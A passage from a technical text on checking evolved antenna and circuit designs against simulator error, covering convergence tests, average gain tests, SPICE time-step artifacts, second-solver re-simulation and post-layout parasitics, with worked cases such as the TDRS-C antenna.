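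Burke demonstrates the effect on a dipole, a straight wire fed in the middle, half a wavelength long and a hundredth of a wavelength in radius. If the wire is divided into ten segments, each is five radii long, which is about where the standard approximation starts to lose accuracy. With 80 segments the computed current was already unstable, and beyond about 310 the input admittance also rose to absurdly large values. With NEC-5's more exact formula for the wire's surface, the admittance converged smoothly up to 5,000 segments.

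An antenna whose gain holds steady down to the solver's limit and then jumps has therefore not failed the convergence test. But the range of segment lengths above that limit may be too narrow to run the test. For the 0.32 mm wire at 8.47 GHz considered earlier, NEC-2's extended kernel allows runs with segments of about 3.5, 1.75 and 0.88 mm on straight sections. The standard kernel's range is too narrow to halve the segment length even once.

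### Time steps and tolerances in SPICE

Circuit simulations can also be tested for convergence. SPICE solves its equations by successive approximation and stops when another round changes the voltages by less than a set tolerance, typically 0.1% plus a microvolt, or about 10 mV at 10 V. The remaining error is usually much smaller, but a fitness function that rewards millivolt accuracy could still rank circuits by that error. If making the tolerance a hundred times tighter changes the score, the original score was partly numerical error.

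SPICE adjusts its time steps during a run, and a long step can jump over a brief pulse. Reducing the maximum step will expose a spike that the first simulation missed. Long steps can also create a signal that no real circuit would produce. Suppose a voltage v decays with time constant τ. The trapezoidal rule, the usual default in SPICE for stepping forward in time, multiplies it at each step of length h by

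(1 − h/2τ) / (1 + h/2τ)

When the time step h is 100 times the time constant τ, each step multiplies the simulated voltage by −0.96. The real voltage would vanish almost at once, but the simulated one flips sign at every step and dies away slowly. A search for an oscillator could select a circuit because of this numerical ringing. The ringing has a period of two time steps, so if halving the step doubles the frequency, the simulator is producing the oscillation.

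Switching to another integration method is a second test for ringing. Gear's methods damp ringing strongly but can also damp real oscillations. The simplest of them, backward Euler, would reduce a lossless oscillation to 39% of its amplitude in one cycle at 20 steps per cycle. An oscillation that disappears under this method may therefore be real, and the engineer needs shorter steps to tell whether it is.

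Simulating a circuit from different starting conditions exposes false steady states. A circuit with feedback can have several sets of voltages that satisfy its equations, and some of these may be unstable. Noise would push a real circuit out of an unstable state at once, but a simulated circuit without noise can stay there indefinitely. Adding a small pulse to the simulation will show whether the state is stable. Many voltage references also have a second stable state in which almost no current flows. SPICE may find the working state even though the real circuit stays off at power-on. Simulating a supply that rises from zero, with every capacitor discharged, tests for this.

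A search could exploit any of these known weaknesses of circuit simulation. The documented case of a search exploiting time-step error, Sims's swimming creatures, comes from simulated mechanics. As far as their designer reported, neither of the evolved transistor circuits with excessive currents described earlier depended on such an error.

### The average gain test

An antenna with no losses must radiate exactly as much power as it receives. High gain in one direction has to come at the expense of others, so the gain averaged over the whole sphere must equal 1:

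G_avg = (1/4π) ∫∫ G(θ,φ) sin θ dθ dφ

G is the gain as a plain ratio, θ is the angle from the vertical and φ is the angle around it. The factor sin θ gives less weight to directions near the poles, where the same range of angles covers less of the sphere. Above a perfect, infinite ground, the average should be 2 because all the power goes into half the sphere. If the model includes losses, the average should equal the fraction of the input power that isn't lost.

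A very short vertical dipole has a gain proportional to sin²θ that does not vary with φ. If a solver reports a maximum gain of 2.9 dBi, a ratio of 1.95, the integrand for the average gain is 1.95 sin³θ. At 30° steps from 0° to 180°, sin³θ is 0, 0.125, 0.650, 1, 0.650, 0.125 and 0, which add up to about 2.55. The integral over φ contributes 2π, which reduces the factor of 1/(4π) to one half. Multiplying 2.55 by one half and by the step of 0.524 radians gives 0.667. The average gain is therefore 1.95 × 0.667 = 1.30, so the simulated antenna radiates 30% more power than is fed into it. Dividing the reported maximum by 1.30 gives 1.5, or 1.76 dBi, the textbook value.

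Cebik ran the test on models of a 14 MHz dipole beside an unconnected wire, with both wires an inch thick. The last column here subtracts 10·log₁₀(G_avg) from the gain that NEC reported:

| Spacing | Reported gain | Average gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 inches | 2.2 dBi | 1.0003 | 2.2 dBi |
| 4 inches | 2.4 dBi | 1.0628 | 2.1 dBi |
| 2 inches | 3.3 dBi | 1.2942 | 2.2 dBi |

Moving the wires closer together seemed to add 1.1 dB of gain, and the error in the power balance accounts for all of it. Cebik made these models by hand, but a search that rewarded gain would have selected for the closer spacing.

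The correction works here because NEC's gain figure depends on the input power, which the program calculates from the voltage and current at the feed. In Burke's NEC-4 tests, faulty source segments distorted the input resistance but barely changed the total radiated power. The correction is less reliable when the imbalance is large or has other causes. In Cebik's tests, a Yagi with rods that narrowed sharply towards their ends had a reported gain of 6.2 dBi and an average gain of 1.25. The correction gives 5.2 dBi, but a better model of the same antenna gave 5.8 dBi. When the imbalance is large, rebuilding the model is safer than correcting the gain.

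Cebik counts a model as passing if its average gain is between 0.95 and 1.05, and as suspect if it is below 0.80 or above 1.20. A passing model can still be off by about 0.2 dB, which could change which of two similar candidates ranks higher.

To run the test in NEC-2, the engineer removes all resistance from the model and requests an average in the *Radiation Pattern (RP)* command, with sample directions that cover the sphere exactly once. NEC-2 also prints a figure for radiated power, but it can't be used as a check. According to the *NEC Output* section of the user's guide, the program calculates this figure by subtracting losses from the input power, so the three always balance.

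The average gain test can also be used to check Richardson extrapolation, because the correct answer is known to be 1. Cebik's *The Average Gain Test Revisited* gives results for a thin dipole with different numbers of segments. The error was 0.00288 with 11 segments and 0.00036 with 31. Making the segments 2.8 times shorter cut the error by a factor of 8, so the order of convergence is 2. Extrapolating from the results for 15 and 31 segments (0.998451 and 0.999640) gives 1.000004, which is about 100 times closer to 1 than the 31-segment result. Some of that closeness is luck, because changing the spacing of the sample directions shifts the average by a few parts in a million.

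Bad models can still pass the average gain test. The square loop with the unstable impedance had an average gain of 0.99. Another of Cebik's antennas, a folded X with sharp corners between thick and thin wires, scored 0.96 even though its results never converged at any segment length. A convergence test catches both. The average gain test would have suited Linden's two tangled antennas. It could have shown whether their power balanced, but not whether crossed wires caused any imbalance.

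### Passive and reciprocal networks

The same principle of energy conservation applies to any network without an internal power source, such as a filter made of resistors, inductors and capacitors. Engineers describe a network with two ports by four ratios. S₁₁ is the wave that returns from port 1 divided by the wave sent into it, S₂₁ is the wave that emerges from port 2 divided by the same input, and S₂₂ and S₁₂ are the equivalents for a wave sent into port 2. The squares give fractions of the power, so a passive network must satisfy

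|S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² ≤ 1

and the same condition with the ports exchanged. A filter with S₁₁ = 0.3 and S₂₁ = 0.98 fails, because 105% of the power would come out.

Testing one port at a time can miss a network that puts out more power than it receives. If all four ratios are 0.6, the squared ratios for each input add up to only 0.72. But when equal waves enter both ports together, each port returns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 times the incoming wave, or 1.44 times the power. A full test checks that total output power does not exceed total input power for any combination of inputs. Networks of ordinary passive parts must also be reciprocal, which means that S₁₂ equals S₂₁. Transistor amplifiers and some magnetic devices are exempt from reciprocity.

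The input resistance of a passive single-port device can't be negative, but Burke reports that NEC-4 often computes negative values for electrically small upright loops near the ground. No evolved antenna is known to have exploited this solver fault, but a search could easily do so, because the computed input power is tiny and the gain is enormous close to the point where the computed resistance passes through zero. The computed VSWR can also be negative. An antenna with a resistance of −25 Ω on a 50 Ω cable has a reflection coefficient of −3, and the standard formula, (1 + 3)/(1 − 3), gives a VSWR of −2. A fitness function that simply rewards low values would rank this above a perfect match, which has a VSWR of 1.

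### Limits for a given size

Small antennas can't have wide bandwidths. L. J. Chu derived the limit in 1948, and a common modern form applies to a lossless antenna that fits inside a sphere of radius a and radiates in the simplest pattern:

Q ≥ 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka), where k = 2π/λ

Q compares the energy stored around the antenna with the power it radiates, and a high Q means a narrow band. An antenna that just fits inside a sphere a tenth of a wavelength across has a ka of 0.314 and a Q of at least 35. With simple tuning, its VSWR stays below 2 over a band of roughly 0.71/Q, which is at most about 2% of the centre frequency. If the simulation gives a 10% band for such an antenna, the engineer should look for resistance in the model, an elaborate matching network or an error.

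Gain has no equally firm limit. In theory, strong opposing currents can give even a tiny antenna very high gain, but its Q would be extremely high. Engineers often use (ka)² + 2ka as the greatest gain to expect without such currents. For an antenna enclosed by a sphere one wavelength across, the formula gives 16.2, or 12.1 dBi. If the simulated gain is much higher, the design may depend on the missing resistance that Linden warned about, or on dimensions too exact for any workshop to achieve.

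### Sweeps around the design point

A search usually scores each design at a few frequencies, so a design with a narrow spike at one of them can win. In a frequency sweep, the engineer also simulates the frequencies between and on either side of those points. The steps have to be smaller than the features of interest. A resonance with a Q of 1,000 at 2,450 MHz is about 2.5 MHz wide, so a sweep in 10 MHz steps could miss it.

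Sweeping an antenna's dimensions can also expose discretisation error. Many programs set the number of segments according to a wire's length, so the number jumps when the length passes a threshold. Real gain varies smoothly with length, so if the computed gain jumps at the same threshold, the segmentation is the likely cause.

Frequency sweeps provided this check for an antenna that appeared to reach a theoretical maximum. In *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007) tried to beat a 42-inch Cisco antenna with a rated gain of 12 dBi between 2,400 and 2,500 MHz. Their genetic programming system built half of each antenna by laying down straight wire and inserting inductors and capacitors, known as loads. It scaled that half to 4.35 wavelengths and mirrored it to make a dipole 8.7 wavelengths long. The NEC-4 simulator then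 computed the gain at right angles to the wire at a single frequency. Fitness depended only on that gain, not on bandwidth or the match to the cable.

The best of about 240,000 antennas in the initial population had a gain of 8.92 dBi. By generation 31 the best had 12.43 dBi, slightly more than the team's estimate of the practical maximum:

10·log₁₀(2L) = 12.406 dBi, for a length L of 8.7 wavelengths

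A gain above the maximum sounds like a solver error, but the formula is an approximation for long antennas that carry the same current along their whole length. The exact gain for such a current, as a ratio, is

2 / ∫ (1 − u²) [sin(πLu) / (πLu)]² du, with u running from −1 to 1

For L = 8.7 this comes to about 17.8, or 12.51 dBi, which is higher than the evolved antenna's figure. Even this value is not a strict ceiling, because a different current could exceed it. The 0.024 dB excess over the estimate is therefore no evidence of an exploit. It is also too small to mean much, since it corresponds to 0.6% of the power. Cebik's simple dipole had a power imbalance of 0.4% with segments about as long as those Koza and colleagues specify, although that error lowered the gain.

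The team ran a frequency sweep as a "reasonableness test", since a steep drop in gain near the design frequency would have cast doubt on whether the antenna was practical. The gain was lowest at the edges of the band, with 11.39 dBi at 2,400 MHz and 10.34 dBi at 2,500 MHz. The antenna sends 21% less power in the intended direction at 2,400 MHz than at the centre of the band, and 38% less at 2,500 MHz. These results rule out a gain spike only a few megahertz wide, but they also show that the antenna doesn't hold 12 dBi across the band. The team notes that Cisco's data sheet gives only a peak value, so the two can't be compared directly.

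A sweep with the same solver and model can't reveal an error that affects every frequency similarly. Missing loss is the most obvious candidate. The paper prints the NEC input file for an example antenna with one inductor in each half, and the file gives neither the inductors nor the wires any resistance. This example is not the winning design, whose diagram gives only inductances and a capacitance. If the winner's model was also lossless, a real copy would have lower gain, by an amount that depends on the quality of its parts. Losing 9.4% of the input power as heat would lower the gain from 12.43 dBi to 12.0 dBi.

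The mesh may also have introduced errors, because the load segments are much shorter than their neighbours. Each load occupies a segment 0.01 wavelengths long, while the text gives a general segment length of 0.05 wavelengths and the example file uses about 0.025. Burke found that unequal segments around a source cause errors in NEC-4, and noted that loads use the same model as sources. His dipole was far thinner than the example's wires, so the size of any error here is unknown. The paper reports neither a convergence test nor an average gain calculation, which would have helped check for such errors. It also reports no results from a second solver or a prototype, so it contains no evidence that the search exploited an error and no measurement to confirm the gain.

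### Accurate answers to the wrong equations

A design can pass all of these checks and still fail validation, for example because the model omits a physical limit or idealises the surroundings. The average gain test cannot detect missing resistance because the engineer removes all resistance before running it. Cebik warns that it may miss faults in loads for the same reason. In the evolved inverter circuit, tighter tolerances would only have given a more precise value for the excessive current.

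Burke says that engineers must usually judge the importance of such errors from experience. In one of his own comparisons, he used NEC-5 to simulate a 6 cm rod on top of a 10 cm metal box, first with each face of the box divided into a 10 by 10 grid and then into a 20 by 20 grid. The two simulations agreed well with each other, but both were slightly shifted in frequency from published measurements, so the finer grid did not remove the discrepancy. The simulated box stood on an infinite metal plane, while the real one stood on a sheet 78 cm square. Burke does not say whether this difference caused the shift.

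## Re-simulating with a second solver

If a solver makes the same error at every mesh size and frequency, more runs in that solver won't expose it. The engineer can instead simulate the finished design in a different program. If the two programs use different approximations, a design that scores well only because of a weakness in one will usually score worse in the other.

### The procedure

The engineer first chooses a second solver that is unlikely to have the same errors as the one used in the search. It must also be able to model the design. A program written for flat circuit boards, for instance, can't check an antenna made of bent wire.

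The next step is to rebuild the design from the drawing or schematic instead of converting the original input file. A converted file carries over any mistakes, such as a wire's diameter entered as its radius, and any idealised surroundings, such as an infinite metal ground. Some parts of the model need rebuilding anyway. For example, a centre-fed dipole with an odd number of segments in NEC-4 normally needs an even number in NEC-5, because NEC-5 places the source at the end of a segment, as Burke explains. For a circuit, the engineer re-enters the netlist, which lists the components and their connections, and takes the transistor models from the manufacturer.

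Each solver needs its own convergence test. When Burke simulated a thick half-wave dipole with long segments, NEC-4 and NEC-5 gave noticeably different input admittances, which he attributed to incomplete convergence.

The engineer should decide how large a difference is acceptable before seeing the results, because it is easy to find an excuse for a gap afterwards. The engineer can set this limit by running both solvers on twenty antennas picked at random from the search's starting population. Suppose the second solver gives these antennas 0.1 dB less gain on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 dB. If the limit is two standard deviations either side of the average, the acceptable range is from 0.4 dB less to 0.2 dB more. A winning antenna that loses 0.9 dB is more than five standard deviations from the average. Since the random antennas share the winner's encoding but have not been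 through selection, this result would suggest that the search had favoured an error in the first solver.

The winning design must also meet its specification in the second solver. If an antenna needs 10 dBi of gain and reaches 10.2 in the first solver but 9.9 in the second, the difference is acceptable but the antenna still fails.

The comparison should cover every quantity that the fitness function used. For the first ST5 antenna, that means the gain at each 5° step and the VSWR at both frequencies. Two radiation pattern plots can look alike even though one antenna misses its VSWR limit. Some differences are smaller than they look, because engineers often express reflected power in decibels below the incoming power. If one solver gives 30 dB and the other gives 25 dB, the reflected power differs only between 0.1% and 0.3% of the incoming power.

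### Ranking the kinds of independence

A second solver can reveal the first solver's errors only where its own errors differ. Suppose both solvers' errors are normally distributed with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the first solver overrates a winner by e, the second will overrate it by ρe on average, leaving a gap of (1 − ρ)e between their results. In the earlier example of 10,000 antennas, the solver overrated the winner by about 0.9 dB. If the second solver's errors were unrelated, the gap would average the full 0.9 dB. With a correlation of 0.8, the second solver would overrate the antenna by about 0.7 dB on average, and the gap of 0.2 dB would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between solvers.

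The options below run from the least independent to the most, except that the last row applies only to circuits.

| Second solver | Errors it can reveal | Assumptions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the same code | Programming and compiler faults, mistakes in the input | The equations and most approximations |
| Another code using the same method | Faults in one code's treatment of sources, joints or nearby wires | Approximations that both codes make, such as thin wires |
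| Another method | Approximations about how current flows on the metal | The dimensions, materials and surroundings that the engineer entered |
| Another device model | Transistor equations used outside their range | Stray resistance and capacitance in the wiring, and any limit that both models omit |

Even closely related programs can give different results. Formato (2010), in *Central Force Optimization Applied to the PBM Suite of Antenna Benchmarks*, used NEC-4 to re-run a published set of antenna problems whose original results came from NEC, possibly in another version. He compared directivity, which is the intensity in one direction divided by the average over all directions. For rows of dipoles end to end, the results agreed to within about 0.5%. For a ring of eight dipoles, NEC-4 gave 6.15 where the published value was about 7.05, a gap of 0.6 dB. For a V-shaped dipole, the values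 were 4.8 and about 5.8, a gap of 0.8 dB. Formato could not identify the cause but suggested differences in the version, compiler or source model.

His later search in NEC-4 found a V-shaped dipole with a directivity of 5.71, close to the published value, but with an angle of 41° between the arms instead of the published optimum of 48°. The different angle suggests that the two models described the antenna differently, but it doesn't show which result is correct.

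NEC-4 and NEC-5 both use the method of moments, but Burke calls their numerical solutions "mostly independent". NEC-4 calculates the electric field at one point on each segment. NEC-5 works from potentials, from which the field can be derived, and takes their differences between neighbouring segments. When the two programs agree, Burke considers the result very likely to be accurate for the idealised model.

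His own tests include an exception. He simulated two long parallel wires and calculated their characteristic impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along them. The exact value for wires of diameter d with centres a distance s apart is about

Z₀ = 120·arccosh(s/d) ohms

The wire models in NEC-4 and NEC-5 nearly agreed, but neither followed this formula when s was less than about twice d. Current in such closely spaced wires crowds onto the sides that face each other, but both models spread it evenly around the circumference, which would give an impedance of about 120·ln(2s/d). At s/d = 2, the exact formula gives 158 Ω and the even-spread formula gives 166 Ω, but at s/d = 1.1 they give 53 Ω and 95 Ω respectively. When Burke rebuilt the wires in NEC-5 as tubes made of small flat patches, the current could vary around the circumference, and the result followed the exact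 formula down to s/d = 1.1.

Using a second solver with a different method removes more of these shared assumptions. The method of moments divides up only the metal. Finite-element programs divide the surrounding space into small blocks, usually tetrahedra, and solve for the field in all of them together. Finite-difference time-domain programs put the space on a grid, send in a pulse, and calculate the fields in small time steps. Both need an artificial boundary where the simulated space ends, and a rectangular grid turns a slanting wire into a staircase. The resulting errors are unlikely to favour the same shapes as NEC's errors. But some grid-based programs use a special formula for wires thinner than a cell, which can bring back the thin-wire assumption.

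Re-simulating a circuit in another SPICE-family program mainly checks the numerical solution, because these programs often use the same transistor equations. Two of them could give the same results for the evolved inverter that drove 210 mA into a transistor's base, since neither would model the transistor burning out. A more detailed device model can correct the predicted current, but it won't predict burnout unless its equations cover that failure.

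### Closely spaced wires in NEC-4 and MININEC

A second solver can reveal an error that a convergence test misses. In *Close-Spaced Wires*, Cebik compared two method-of-moments programs, NEC-4 and MININEC, by simulating a 14 MHz dipole beside an unconnected 21 MHz dipole. As he moved the wires from 12 inches apart to 2 inches, the gain changed by less than 0.06 dB in MININEC but rose by more than 1 dB in NEC-4, with almost all of the rise at spacings below about 8 inches.

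He then added an extra wire in front of the driven element of a three-element Yagi. In his first models the segments on neighbouring wires did not line up, and the results converged poorly. NEC-4's gain ranged from 6.81 to 9.35 dBi with the extra wire 4 inches away, depending on the wire's length. Cebik rebuilt the models with about three times as many segments, properly aligned. Doubling the number again changed the gain by only about 0.01 dB. These are the results from the better models with the extra wire 3 inches away:

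| Length of driven element : extra wire | MININEC gain | NEC-4 gain |
|---|---|---|
| No extra wire | 8.01 dBi | 8.12 dBi |
| 2:1 | 8.01 dBi | 8.40 dBi |
| 3:2 | 8.00 dBi | 8.33 dBi |
| 4:3 | 8.01 dBi | 7.40 dBi |

Careful modelling reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. NEC-4 gives 0.72 dB less gain with the 4:3 wire than without it, even though the mesh had converged. A search that used NEC-4 and rewarded gain would have kept the 2:1 wire because it appeared to add 0.28 dB. The acceptable difference can't be zero, because the two programs differ by 0.11 dB even on the ordinary Yagi (first row).

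Cebik suspected NEC-4 but acknowledged that plausible-looking results do not validate a program. The average gain test described earlier provides evidence that NEC was wrong about the dipole, because correcting for the power imbalance at a spacing of 2 inches removed its extra gain. MININEC's result at that spacing may also be wrong, because the centres of the wires are only two diameters apart and MININEC also treats wires as thin. An evolutionary search could exploit NEC's error, but none did here, because Cebik drew all these antennas by hand.

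### Evolved antennas in HFSS

In *Research on simulation consistency between NEC and HFSS on strange antenna*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2013) compared NEC with HFSS, a commercial finite-element program, to see whether NEC could reliably score the odd shapes that evolutionary algorithms produce. They concluded that NEC is reliable for strange wire antennas but not for patch antennas, which radiate from a metal surface.

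The comparison uses HFSS as the reference for accuracy. Separate evidence suggests that NEC is poorly suited to patch antennas. Burke explains that the surface equation in NEC-4 and earlier versions works only for closed, perfectly conducting surfaces, and that even a moderately thin plate, modelled as a flat box, may give inaccurate results. A typical patch antenna is a thin metal sheet on an insulating board, so it falls well outside these limits.

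The finding about wire antennas supports NEC's general accuracy, but selection favours designs that the simulator overrates, so the engineer still has to re-simulate the winner. *Evolutionary Design of a Wide Band Flat Wire Antenna* reports such a test for an antenna evolved with NEC-2 for the 2.4, 5.2 and 5.8 GHz wireless bands, with a computed gain above 10 dB. HFSS results for the finished antenna agreed very well with those from NEC-2, so the design is unlikely to have depended on an error peculiar to NEC-2.

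### A feed wire that joined the antenna

*Robust Feed Modeling of the Asymmetric Planar Mesh Dipole-Type Antenna* (Rayno and Linden, 2019) describes software that evolves flat antennas for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. A typical tag chip has a resistance of 16 Ω and a capacitive reactance of 148 Ω, so the antenna needs a matching resistance and an equal inductive reactance to cancel the chip's. The search scored candidates in WIPL-D, a method-of-moments program that applies the source voltage to a short wire. The engineers intended this wire only as a convenient stand-in for the real connection, but the search could change its length and thickness. The search made the wire long and thin, so the required inductance came from the wire instead of the antenna.

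The inductance of a straight wire of length l and radius a at high frequency shows how easy this was:

L ≈ 0.2·l·[ln(2l/a) − 1] nanohenries, with l and a in millimetres

At 915 MHz, a common frequency for these tags, a wire 2 mm long and 0.5 mm in radius has a reactance of about 2.5 Ω. A wire 22 mm long and 0.05 mm in radius has about 146 Ω, nearly all the reactance the chip requires.

The engineers noticed the problem when they exported the antennas to Axiem, another method-of-moments program. Axiem applies the voltage along the edge of a flat conductor and has no feed wire, so its results were hard to match with WIPL-D's. Other solvers that could model the long wire gave results reasonably close to WIPL-D's, and Rayno and Linden say that the search had produced a working antenna, though one that was harder to manufacture. The search had therefore exploited an idealised part of the model,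 but there is no evidence that WIPL-D calculated the wire's behaviour wrongly or that the antenna would have failed.

Rayno and Linden tried several ways of modelling the feed, using a third solver as a tie-breaker when necessary. They settled on a feed wire whose length and diameter depend only on the wavelength, with a flat strip replacing the rest of the original wire. The dimensions were a compromise, because WIPL-D is most accurate when a wire's length is more than 30 times its radius, but Axiem has difficulty reproducing a very thin feed. With the new model, the two programs gave similar reflections and closely matching gains for two test antennas with an ordinary 50 Ω connection. The search could still meet the RFID specification when it could no longer use the feed wire.

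### The TDRS-C antenna

*Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, by Globus, Linden and Lohn, gives the fullest account of re-simulating an evolved antenna with a second solver. The team set out to design an element for the antenna array on TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. The array has 46 identical elements, and each needed a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead, above 10 dBic out to 20° from that direction, and below 5 dBic beyond 30°. The original plan was to use one type of element to receive at 2,200 to 2,300 MHz and another to transmit and receive at 2,030 to 2,113.5 MHz. The team looked for a single design that could do both.

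The team restricted the search to a Yagi made of crossed wires. A list of numbers between 0 and 1 set the antenna's height, the size of each cross and the spacing between crosses. NEC-4 calculated the gain and VSWR at six frequencies, with the antenna above an infinite metal plane. The fitness function rewarded gain up to 15.25 dBic straight ahead and 10.25 dBic at 20°. Both figures included a 0.25 dB safety margin because, the team noted, simulation is never completely accurate.

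The search had three stages:

1. About 150 runs of a genetic algorithm each evaluated up to 50,000 antennas.
2. The best antenna from each run became the starting point for a hill climb, which makes random changes and keeps the improvements, with up to 100,000 evaluations.
3. The 23 best results went through another hill climb of up to 100,000 evaluations each.

These limits allow nearly 25 million simulations in total. Most of the 23 final designs almost met the specification, and one exceeded it. Solver error can easily produce a single success among so many attempts, so an independent check was especially valuable.

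The team analysed the successful design in WIPL-D, which they considered more accurate, and used another evolutionary algorithm to make minor changes to it. They then built the antenna, which was 47 cm high with 15 crosses, and measured it in a test chamber. Both their paper and the account by Linden and colleagues describe the measurements as "largely consistent" with simulation. Neither gives WIPL-D's figures for the design before the changes, so we can't tell whether NEC-4's results for it were too favourable.

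Once an engineer has tuned a design in the second solver, that solver is no longer an independent check, because the tuning selects for its errors just as the original search selected for the first solver's. Suppose the engineer tries 1,000 small variations whose true gains have a standard deviation of 0.1 dB, and the second solver's errors have the same spread. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.14 dB. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be 3.24 × 0.14 ≈ 0.46 dB above the average score. Half of that is error, so the second solver would overrate the chosen design by about 0.23 dB, nearly as large as the TDRS-C team's safety margin. Choosing the best of several finalists by their scores in the second solver has the same effect on a smaller scale.

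Tuning a design in a better solver can still improve the real antenna, but the final performance figure then needs support from a check that played no part in the tuning. For TDRS-C, the chamber measurements provided that support. A third solver could have provided some, preferably one using finite elements or a time-domain grid, since NEC-4 and WIPL-D both use the method of moments.

### Circuits that failed in SPICE

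For evolved circuits, researchers have counted how many winners failed in a more detailed simulator. *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator* (Žaloudek and Sekanina, 2008) describes a simulator for evolving logic circuits from individual transistors, a task for which SPICE was too slow to score enough candidates. The simulator replaces voltages with six values: strong 1, weak 1, strong 0, weak 0, disconnected and undefined. It traces a strong 1 from the power supply through every transistor that is switched on, weakening the signal where that type of transistor would degrade it. It then traces weak 1s, strong 0s and weak 0s in the same way. If opposing signals meet, the output is undefined.

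This simulator was about 209 times faster than SPICE and ran 10,000 generations of a four-input gate in about eight seconds. At that speed, a run of 500,000 generations takes about seven minutes, compared with nearly a day in SPICE. The search also followed rules that kept candidates close to normal practice, such as connecting a transistor's controlling terminal only to one of the circuit's inputs.

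Žaloudek and Sekanina then tested the winners in SPICE. Their larger circuits were a gate that switches between two logic functions (NAND and NOR), a multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs, and a full adder, which adds three binary digits. Converted from percentages to numbers of runs, the results were:

| Circuit | Most transistors allowed | Runs | Perfect score in fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
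|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND/NOR | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 |
| Full adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Full adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Full adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Full adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 323 circuits with perfect scores, 217 failed in SPICE. Among the 67 faulty NAND/NOR gates, 55 gave a wrong output for only one of the eight input combinations, 11 for two and one for four. The output generally had the right shape over time but was severely degraded for certain inputs. Žaloudek and Sekanina attribute this to the transistor physics that their fast simulator leaves out, which makes the simulator an out-of-range model. SPICE is more credible here because it calculates the voltages and currents that the fast simulator reduces to six values. The paper reports no hardware tests.

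The multiplexer results suggest that selection favored circuits the fast simulator got wrong, but the counts don't prove it, because nobody measured how often the simulator was wrong about unselected circuits. Lowering the limit from 15 transistors to 8 reduced the share of winners that worked in SPICE from 49% to 20%. One explanation is that a tight limit excludes many sound circuits but still allows circuits that work only in the fast simulator. The adders show a similar decline, but the numbers are very small.

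Simple circuits did better. For basic gates the search rediscovered standard designs, and its two-input XOR gate worked in SPICE with input pulses as short as 1.5 nanoseconds and with up to ten other gates connected to its output. The fast simulator was also useful for some of the harder problems. One NAND/NOR gate that passed in SPICE needs 10 transistors, while a version built from standard gates needs 14. Checking 100 winners in SPICE takes very little time compared with using SPICE for the whole search, so a high failure rate may be tolerable if every winner is checked.

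### After the layout

A circuit can pass a SPICE simulation and fail when SPICE simulates it again with a more complete netlist. The metal tracks between transistors on a chip have resistance and capacitance, called parasitics, that the original schematic omits. After the engineer draws the layout, an extraction program estimates the parasitics from its geometry and adds them to the netlist. If the simulator and transistor models stay the same, the second simulation can reveal problems caused by the missing parasitics, but not errors in the transistor equations.

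An amplifier stage with an output resistance of 10 kΩ driving a capacitance of 50 femtofarads (fF) has a bandwidth of 1/(2πRC), or 318 MHz. If the layout adds 20 fF, the bandwidth falls to 227 MHz. A search that rewards bandwidth will tend to reduce the capacitances in the schematic, and the smaller they are, the more the 20 fF missing from the schematic lowers the bandwidth.

Recent automated design methods include this step. *RoSE-Opt* (2024) presents a system that sizes circuit components with reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns from rewards. Like an evolutionary algorithm, the system optimises a simulated score. According to the paper, choosing component sizes without accounting for parasitics can't guarantee that the circuit will meet its specification after layout, and the first layout often performs somewhat worse than intended. The system automatically generates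 a layout, simulates it, and divides the post-layout result by the pre-layout result. It uses this ratio as a discount factor in the next attempt.

The amplifier stage shows why one correction may not be enough. The ratio of the bandwidth after layout to the schematic bandwidth is 227/318, or 0.71, so an engineer who needs 318 MHz after layout might aim for 318/0.71, or about 446 MHz, in the schematic. That requires a capacitance of 36 fF. With the same 20 fF of parasitics, the bandwidth after layout is 286 MHz, which is still too low, so the engineer has to repeat the correction. The engineer is then using the layout simulation to guide the design, so it is no longer an independent check, and the same is true of a solver used for tuning.

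### Reading a disagreement

A disagreement shows that at least one solver's result is wrong for the intended design, but not which one. Mistakes in the input are worth ruling out first. The two results may even be different quantities. For example, a linearly polarised antenna with a gain of 5 dBi has a gain of only 2 dBic, because the power in a linearly polarised wave divides equally between the two directions of circular polarisation.

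The form of the disagreement helps to narrow down the cause:

| What the engineer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks as both meshes become finer | Discretisation error |
| The curves have the same shape but one is shifted in frequency | Different current approximations, or slightly different dimensions |
| The gain differs by the same amount in every direction | Wrong input power, missing loss, or different definitions of gain |
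| The radiation patterns agree but the impedances do not | The model of the source or of a nearby joint |
| The gap disappears when the engineer removes one part | An approximation that fails for that part |

Burke gives examples of two of these. NEC-5 typically puts an antenna's resonance at a slightly lower frequency than NEC-4 does, because NEC-5 approximates the current with straight lines instead of sinusoids. This shift may not matter for a wideband antenna, but it could determine whether a narrowband one passes. In models of ships' hulls, NEC-4's surface equation gave reasonable radiation patterns but inaccurate impedances for antennas connected to the hull.

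A newer or more expensive solver is not always better. NEC-5 is more accurate than NEC-4 for most of the structures in Burke's manual, but NEC-4 converges faster for dipoles, and he thinks it may remain preferable for antennas such as Yagis, where the exact resonant frequency matters. Checking results against a physical law is a better way to judge a solver than going by its reputation. If the simulated power balances in one solver and not in the other, that is direct evidence against the one that fails.

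A third solver can help if its assumptions differ from those of both others, but the majority result can be wrong. In Burke's test of parallel wires, a majority vote would have favored NEC-4 and NEC-5's wire model over the patch model, which was correct. In the RFID case, most of the solvers accepted the long feed wire, but Axiem's differing result drew attention to a part of the model that the search should never have controlled.

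When the cause remains unclear, the engineer can measure a prototype or change the design to avoid the doubtful feature. In Cebik's Yagi, moving the extra wire from 3 inches to 9 inches away brought the gain NEC-4 calculated to within 0.02 dB of the gain it calculated without the wire.

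## Tolerance analysis: simulating manufacturing variation

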